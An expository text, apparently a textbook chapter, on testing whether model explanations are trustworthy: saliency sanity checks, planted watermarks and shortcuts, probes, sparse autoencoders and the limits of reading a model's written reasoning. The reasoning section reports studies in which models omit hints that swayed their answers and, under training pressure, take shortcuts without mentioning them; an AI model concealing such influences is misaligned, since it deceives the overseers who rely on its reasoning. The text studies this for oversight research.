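A heatmap that covers the dog in a photograph looks right whether or not the network used the dog, and with an ordinary trained model nobody knows whether it did. To find out how often explanations mislead people about such models, researchers plant a fault themselves. For instance, they add a watermark to the dog photographs in the training data, then check whether an explanation reveals the fault.

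The right answer was also known in two experiments on tabular data described earlier. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on pure noise, and Bilodeau and colleagues compared attributions with the measured effect of changing a feature. The experiments below use image classifiers, where a planted mark, such as a watermark, has an exact location. If a heatmap highlights the watermark, we also need to see the heatmap for a model that does not use it.

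### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working towards the input. In the other, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. A heatmap that stays the same despite these changes cannot help anyone debug the trained network.

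Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient heatmap that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps did not change no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

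Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. On a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible in the map after several rounds of scrambling. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored plus and minus signs, the ranking of pixels still resembled the original, but the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers if they kept the signs. Because the method multiplies slopes by the input's distance from the baseline, the picture remains visible in the map even when the slopes are random.

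Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail the checks because of the task. Most test photographs contain a single object, and even an untrained network responds to its outline, so the correct map for the trained network may look much like the untrained network's map. They therefore combined two small photographs in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed the check on this task because it highlighted both pictures for the untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one.

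A method can also pass for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, a common score that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They proved that maps of pure noise get close to the best possible result, because noise before scrambling never resembles noise after it. In their own test, which blurs parts of an image and measures how the output changes, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 ranking.

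*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the checks on other models and confirmed that methods that do not modify the gradients react to scrambled weights. An analyst can therefore use a sanity check to reject a method for a particular model and task, but a pass is weak evidence that the method is faithful, and the analyst should not use the scores to decide which method is best.

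### Four planted bugs

A model with random weights is an extreme case. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four faults that engineers might meet in practice and tested a range of attribution methods on them.

| Bug | How they planted it | Did attributions reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Background shortcut | Put every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Yes, with most methods |
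| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | No: maps for the same image with a right and a wrong label had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 |
| Lost weights | Reset a trained network's weights from the top layer down | Not with guided backpropagation and related methods |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or general photographs | Often not to the eye, although the ranking of pixels mostly changed |

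The heatmaps' one clear success was detecting the background shortcut. The network scored 97% on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had certainly learned the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues report similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 between the heatmaps and an answer key. But that key weights the background by the attribution the same method gives it when the animal is absent, so a high score partly reflects the method's consistency with its own output. Against a simpler key that puts all the importance on the background, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

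They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's prediction and a heatmap, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One of the three methods, SmoothGrad, averages gradient heatmaps over noisy copies of the image. The table gives median ratings.

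| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the models with wrong labels, lost weights or unfamiliar breeds, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the heatmaps. They were less sure about the model with the background shortcut, and some recommended it. Testers who saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps gave that model the same median rating as the sound model. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may behave differently on tasks where they have no expertise. Such people would have trouble spotting a wrong prediction, so they would depend more on the heatmaps.

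### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the background test, the experimenters also knew the right answer, which an engineer with a new model would not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied engineers who do not know what to look for. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images in one class. To confirm that a model relied on this mark, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the mark if it then put more than 85% of these images in the marked class, and as normal if it put fewer than 10% there.

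The heatmaps are some help to an engineer who already suspects the tag and picks an X-ray that contains it. On hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. No method reliably revealed the blur.

The heatmaps also produced false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged images to normal models, which ignored the tag, the heatmaps for hand X-rays still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the tag-only map. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag, so an engineer could not have told from those heatmaps which model had the fault.

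To test whether the methods could reveal unsuspected shortcuts, the researchers compared the maps of faulty and normal models on images without the mark. They reasoned that an engineer would get no warning if the maps looked alike. In the tag experiments, three of the four methods had similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity by the study's rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But the difference would rarely help an engineer, who has no normal model to compare with and cannot see a tag that is not in the picture.

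The stronger evidence comes from a study of 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some of them learned in advance that the model might rely on a shortcut. Besides SmoothGrad, the study covered TCAV, which tests how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user names and illustrates with examples, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. These are the median recommendations, again from 1 to 5:

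| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made participants more careful: those not warned about the possible shortcut rated the shortcut model 3 instead of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company could well deploy a model with that rating. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they knew about the possible shortcut and had a method that tests for it by name.

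### A watermark that the model does not use

The false alarms suggest that a heatmap may highlight a tag because the tag is easy to see. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of what the model has learned. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent white logo appears on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helps to identify dogs. In the balanced version, the logo appears on half of each, and in the last version it appears on none. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

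The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher dog score than a random cat image. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

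The score of the first group falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stops predicting the class, while the balanced group stays at 0.89. An engineer would want an explanation to distinguish these two groups. Clark and colleagues ran five attribution methods on every test image, with and without the watermark, and calculated

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the watermark}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole image}}.$$

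If attributions reflected the shortcut, this ratio would be high for the confounded networks and lower for the rest. If they mainly reflected suppression, it would also be high for the balanced networks, which may use the watermark to remove its effect on the pixels underneath. The ratio was around 2 for images with the watermark and around 1 for images without it, whichever data the network had trained on. The next table shows the percentage of the variation in the ratio that each difference explains. Deconvolution is a relative of guided backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, and its two versions divide it by different rules.

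| Method | Test image has a watermark or not | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced or watermark-free training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 2 | 13 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 13 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | 10 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | 17 |

The presence of the watermark explains 45% to 67% of the variation, and its relation to the class explains at most 3%. The last column shows that training has an effect, but not a helpful one. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance, although they could not have learned the shortcut. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, also gave more importance to the watermarked area.

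A second experiment gave a similar result with lightness in place of a watermark. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images in a set of 30,000 photographs. The AUROC of networks trained on these images fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on test data where lightness was unrelated to the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images, regardless of how the networks had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, reacted to the changes in lightness only in the networks that had learned to use them.

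### The horse and the photographer's watermark

These results call into question the best-known success of explanation methods. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a classifier trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Its average precision on horses was 80%, against 82% for a deep network. But its LRP heatmap for one horse photograph was brightest in the lower left corner, on a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which the benchmark's creators had overlooked. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's reactions.

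*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) retells the case to illustrate how explanations expose such models. Clark and colleagues object that a bright tag might have stood out in the heatmap even if the classifier had not used it. Their experiment supports this objection, so the heatmap alone is poor evidence of a shortcut.

But Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits establish that the classifier used the tag, and would do so even if the heatmap had been random noise. The heatmap helped the researchers decide what to test. Clark and colleagues call for re-evaluating earlier successes of this kind, which is justified for studies that relied on heatmaps without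 changing the input.

The faulty classifier also used an older technique than a deep network. It summarised small patches of an image as statistics, called Fisher vectors, and fed them to a linear model. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a deep network on the same photograph. Removing the tag hardly changed its prediction, and its heatmap highlighted the horse and rider instead of the tag. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Clark and colleagues, because the heatmap gave little importance to a visible tag that the model did not use. The evidence is limited because it comes from selected images and class averages, and because the two classifiers needed different LRP rules.

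*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained another deep network on the same collection, found that the tag received high relevance, and concluded that this network had the fault too. That conclusion needs support from edited images, given the results of Clark and colleagues' experiment.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted or suspected. They used a procedure called SpRAy to sort a deep network's heatmaps into groups of similar ones. One group of heatmaps, for aeroplane images, showed high importance along the borders, where the photographs had been padded to make them square. Inspecting heatmaps by eye had not revealed this. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. Attributions can therefore help people find unknown shortcuts if they examine many heatmaps together and test what they find.

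In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) report that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images lack the shortcut. Both conditions are common in medicine, where data are scarce.

### Weaknesses of the watermark experiment

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution, so their maps don't show whether the watermark counted for or against a class. The sign may matter a great deal, because in the 2018 sanity checks the signs of Integrated Gradients attributions changed when the weights were scrambled, while the absolute values kept the shape of the bird. In Delzer and Bender's example with faces, a bold watermark usually goes with smiling, and signed LRP maps show it as evidence for "smiling" and against "not smiling". A confounded network in the cat and dog experiment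 should similarly treat the watermark as evidence for "dog", but there is no reason to expect this of a balanced network. Signed maps might therefore separate the two groups better, although Delzer and Bender's example does not include a network that ignores the watermark.

The 3% figure also slightly understates how much the relation to the class explains. It comes from pooling images with and without the watermark, where the watermark's presence alone explains 61% to 70% of the variation. The relation to the class explains roughly 5% to 10% of the remaining variation, which is still too little to diagnose a single model.

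Default settings account for part of the result. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP usually use a baseline of zero, or black. In a linear model with slope $s$, a bright pixel stored as 0.9 gets an attribution of $0.9s$. If we store the same picture with inverted values, the pixel becomes 0.1, the slope becomes $-s$ and the attribution becomes $-0.1s$. This is one-ninth the magnitude, although the picture and the prediction are unchanged.

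Clark and colleagues ran this test on their networks. With inverted values, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present, while deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more. An engineer could try other baselines, but would not know which one was right without already knowing the fault. The same problem can occur in tabular data. If a lender codes "no late payments" as 0, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline will always give that value an attribution of zero, even if the loan decision depended on it.

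All the cat and dog networks were small, with three convolutional layers, and learned from 6,720 images. The deep network in the horse case had first trained on a much larger collection, which Lapuschkin and colleagues think made it less sensitive to the tag. We don't know whether Clark and colleagues' result holds for large pre-trained networks. Repeating the experiment with such a network and signed maps would address the two most serious objections.

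The planted faults are artificial as well. The logo covers about 12% of the image and is much brighter than most of the area it covers, so the experiment may overstate how strongly ordinary image features are assigned importance. Artificial faults can also make explanations look better than they are. If researchers insert a bright lesion into a scan and a heatmap highlights it, the method may only be responding to brightness. Clark and colleagues recommend test features that blend into their surroundings.

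### Confirming a shortcut that someone suspects

Attributions work better when an engineer already suspects a specific shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise choosing images that contain the suspected mark and computing the attribution for the class associated with it. The attributions' false alarms show that the engineer also needs a comparison, which can be a model that does not use the mark or an edited copy of the image.

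Some recent experiments vary how much a model relies on the mark. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of training images and put the same patch on test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, networks increasingly mistook the ships for dogs, and a larger share of the most important pixels fell inside the patch. A useful method should show this increase, but the method traces predictions back to regions of the training images, so the share could also have risen just because more of those images contained the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a similar design, with coloured blocks in 0% to 100% of the training images, to check whether the importance of real image content falls as networks come to depend on the blocks.

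*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports a stronger result for classifiers that take both an image and a text. In one task, planting a marker in the image raised the image's average share of the attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged every image shortcut tested and gave no false alarms. But each group had at most 15 inputs. The false-alarm test also used inputs without the shortcut, so it does not show whether the method would wrongly flag a visible marker that the model ignores.

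Comparing models directly may work better. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance for each of three models, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ over a whole dataset. This reduces the influence of marks that receive high importance in every model simply because they are bright.

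Even a confirmed dependence is not always a fault. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that unusual behaviour in a medical model can be clinically valid but rare, so experts often have to inspect the cases. Clark and colleagues' balanced networks may use the watermark as a suppressor, and removing that dependence could make their predictions worse.

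## Experiments on language models

A language model predicts text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The model represents each piece as a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Suppose a bank uses a language model to draft recommendations on loan applications, and a validator wants to know whether an applicant's nationality influences them. The validator can use a probe to look for nationality in the activations, use a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into nameable parts, or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. None of these methods is enough on its own to show whether nationality influences the recommendations.

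### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. The validator runs the model on a few thousand applications, records the activations $a$ at one layer, and fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in

$$P(\text{foreign national}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The language model itself does not change. If the probe is accurate on new applications, that layer holds information about nationality in a form that a simple formula can extract.

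Concluding from an accurate probe that nationality influences the recommendations would be misuse. The layer may encode nationality only because the application form states it, and later layers may not use it. A failed probe does not rule out influence, because the information may be in another layer or encoded in a way the probe misses. To test for influence, the validator can change the nationality on the forms and compare the recommendations.

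Even the narrower conclusion, that the model has learned to represent something, needs care. People often compare a probe's accuracy with guessing, which is too low a baseline.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotional situations, but it had run many tests without correcting for their number. At a threshold of 5%, a thousand tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

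*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has a similar problem. It collects reports of methods that gave plausible findings on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. These methods include probes, sparse autoencoders and feature attribution, where some heatmaps changed little when the weights were scrambled. They also include circuit discovery and causal abstraction, which intervene in the network. Circuit discovery looks for a subset of components that produces a behaviour, and causal abstraction matches components to the steps of a simpler algorithm.

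The paper adds a demonstration on BERT, an early language model, using random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon. The correction does not help when a probe does far better than chance, because the words "awful" and "superb" produce different activations whatever the weights are, and a probe on a random network can learn to tell them apart.

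A fairer comparison is with the same network after randomizing its weights. The researcher makes $B$ randomized copies, trains a probe on each, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies whose probe does at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach $p = 1/21$, or 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three tests with 100 copies each. The last test used Pythia-160m, a small research model.

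| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a naive guess | Compared with randomized copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers do better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Much better | The last layers do slightly better |

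BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the result in the first row. Its lead over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed that lead. But the probe's accuracy, though well above chance, is not evidence of learning in this set-up. In the geography test, the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model starts with for each word. Those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Pythia had therefore learned some geography, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

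### Explanations as estimates

The broader proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the measured effect of a drug. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they measure its errors. A question $q$ might be what the network would output if someone set a certain activation to zero. The score of an explanation $e$ is its average error over such questions,

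$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer predicted by } e)\big],$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two answers. Researchers would report the remaining error and its uncertainty, and test the explanation against alternatives such as random weights or shuffled labels.

More data does not help if several explanations fit equally well, as in a small network that the paper constructs. The network copies a yes-or-no input to two components, A and B, and outputs yes if either is on. The output stays correct when a researcher switches off either component, so the other alone seems to explain the behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them, because they are the same size. Forcing B on when the input is no does help, because the output becomes yes, which "A alone" does not predict. Without such an experiment, the researcher should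 report all the candidate explanations.

The paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. An explanation can pass it and still be wrong, because passing shows only that training made a difference. Researchers could also choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, although they would have to disclose the choice. The proposal exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses.

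### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading activations one by one is rarely informative. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

Training adjusts the directions $d_j$ so that the sum comes close to the original while few of them are active at once. Researchers call each direction a feature, although it is not an input like the features of a credit model. To name an SAE feature, they usually show another language model the texts where the feature is most active and ask for a description, such as "legal terminology". The automatic interpretability score measures how well this description predicts where the feature is active in other text.

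If an SAE feature labelled "nationality" is inactive on loan applications, it would be misuse for a validator to conclude that the model ignores nationality, because the SAE may have missed part of the information. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists as a known pitfall that an SAE feature can stay inactive on some examples of its own concept. An active feature would not prove that the feature influences the model's output either. The label describes when the feature is active, and the validator would have to change the feature's value to learn what it does.

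A high interpretability score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

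The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs did distinguish trained from random networks, for one-layer models and for models of chess games. They found another difference that the scores do not capture. SAE features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. "Active on the word *bank*" is accurate and gets a high score, but it describes nothing that the model learned. Heap and colleagues accept that some SAE features clearly come from learned computation, but they object to using average scores as proof.

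In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or let them move only a limited distance from a random start, and compared the resulting SAEs with fully trained ones on the usual tests.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations it reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
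| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few SAE features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that the tests barely separate a good dictionary from a heavily restricted one, not that trained SAEs are no better than noise. One of the partly random versions, which matched the trained SAEs on interpretability, kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or higher. If $r$ is the start and $t$ is any direction at right angles to it, both of unit length, then $0.8r + 0.6t$ meets that limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to $t$. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity near zero, so this limit leaves a lot of room for learning.

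In their other experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. The SAEs mostly found the common features, so a validator should be most sceptical when an SAE shows no sign of a rare concept.

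### Google DeepMind's negative results

SAEs could be useful without recovering every true feature. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful user requests to a chat model. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included harmful requests disguised in ways the training data did not contain. They expected classifiers based on a few SAE features to do better on the new prompts than ordinary probes, because ordinary probes have more opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

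On the new prompts, an ordinary linear probe instead outperformed the best single SAE feature, with an AUROC of 0.999 (1 is perfect). Combining five or more SAE features closed most of the gap, but these classifiers still lost more accuracy on the new prompts than the ordinary probe did. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment does not test whether SAEs split activations into the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make a classifier that uses few features generalize better. He thinks a fairer test would let people use the labels, for instance to remove features they recognise as irrelevant. In earlier work, he and others had used this approach to remove a model's reliance on gender without data that isolated gender. However, a simple method that deletes gendered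 words later did well on the same task. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was also based on several failed applications and known defects of SAEs.

Marks is right about the classifiers, but his objection doesn't apply to another of the team's measurements. The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on the number of SAE features. On the new prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations. After further training of the SAE on chat data, the gap was 0.039. The reconstructions were therefore missing some information about harmful intent.

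SAEs did help the team find faults in their data. When the researchers inspected the SAE features that their classifiers used, they noticed that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the final comparison, which also helped the competing probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could reveal such patterns too, but did not rule out that SAEs are useful elsewhere. The evidence supports using SAEs to suggest what to check, and using linear probes as low-compute detectors on the kinds of input they have been tested on.

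### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and this text is easy to take as an explanation of the answer. In the loan example, the written reasoning might cover income and debts but not nationality. Treating that omission as evidence that nationality had no influence would be misuse.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Because the models answered differently without the hint, the cases where they didn't mention it are strong evidence that their reasoning left out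 something that affected the answer. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages are not a guide to current models.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions and justifies each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other tests, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or rephrase it, and see whether the answer changes. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, because reasoning can appear faithful and still omit a factor readers need to know about.

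Training can make the omissions worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so a validator who counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The run that put pressure on the reasoning was small and did not produce a released model.

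Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because the same figures show that the model mentioned almost nine in ten of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run. A mentioned shortcut is worth investigating, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model took none.

### Standards of evidence proposed in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 address conclusions that go beyond the experiment's evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) matches each kind of evidence with the wording it supports, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example.

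| Evidence | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new attacks |
| For one prompt, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this case | It would work for other prompts |

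Joshi and colleagues had AI models compare 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supports. They warn against reading this figure as a measure of unreliable findings. Their coding counts "encodes" as a strong causal claim, for example, but many researchers use the word loosely to mean that a probe can extract the information.

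Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, would require a paper to state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. The main text would have to list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. They object to papers that instead offer a good score, such as a measure of how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. In the network with components A and B, "A alone" gets a perfect score of this kind but is incomplete.

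Their evidence that researchers neglect assumptions is weaker than their argument for stating them, which does not depend on that evidence. None of the ten papers they first examined had a section on assumptions, but they chose those papers deliberately and only one person coded them. They report the same result for 30 papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found such a section.

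*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that labelling what a component means requires matched tests that intervene on it, even when the component matters for the model's behaviour, a probe can extract information from it, and researchers can remove and restore its effects.

Lan and colleagues doubt that fixed rules are enough, because methods change quickly. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their experiments were not comparable. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticism of published work at any time. Recurring lessons would become guidelines. Their first suggestions include running each method on a random baseline, testing randomly chosen examples as well as favourable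 ones, and intervening on the model before making a causal claim. They stress that passing these checks would not certify a study, and that nobody should rely on the system until researchers have tested and refined it.

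## How far methods, repeated runs and quality scores disagree

Two explanations of the same loan refusal may give different main reasons. One may be wrong, for example because the software drew too small a sample, but both can be right if they answer different questions or describe different models. Disagreement can come from the choice of method, chance variation between runs, how a feature is encoded, or the choice among equally accurate models.

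### Different methods on one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often run into contradictory explanations. Most counted explanations as contradictory when the top features, their order or their signs differed. Hardly anyone compared the raw numbers, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

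Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods. For a neural network trained on the seven features of the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same patches and agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

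On the tabular data, the gradient methods fell into two camps. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each slope by the input's value, but there was little agreement between the camps. A linear model shows why. Suppose a lender's risk score is

$$f = 2 \times \text{late payments} + 0.5 \times \text{open accounts},$$

and an applicant has one late payment and ten open accounts, for a score of 7. The gradients are 2 and 0.5, so late payments come first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 2 and 5, so open accounts come first. Both results are exact. One more late payment would raise the score more than one more account, but the ten accounts together contribute more of the 7 points.

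*GRANITE* (2026) examines two further reasons why methods disagree. Methods differ in how they divide joint effects among features and in how they treat correlated features. GRANITE divides the data into regions where these differences matter little, so the methods give similar answers within each region.

Newer comparisons still find disagreement, mostly about order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME in a credit-risk test. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but their rankings of those eight correlated at only 0.43, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. An engineer who wants a list of features to check could use either method, but the choice would matter to a lender who has to state the main reason for refusing a loan.

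Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Repeated runs of one method

SHAP can also give different explanations of the same prediction when it is run more than once. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used KernelSHAP to explain one prediction of one model five times. KernelSHAP fills in missing features from a sample of reference cases, and each run drew a new sample of 100 cases, a size common in the software's tutorials.

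The results varied greatly between datasets. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A method for choosing more representative reference cases reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, about credit and diabetes, the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

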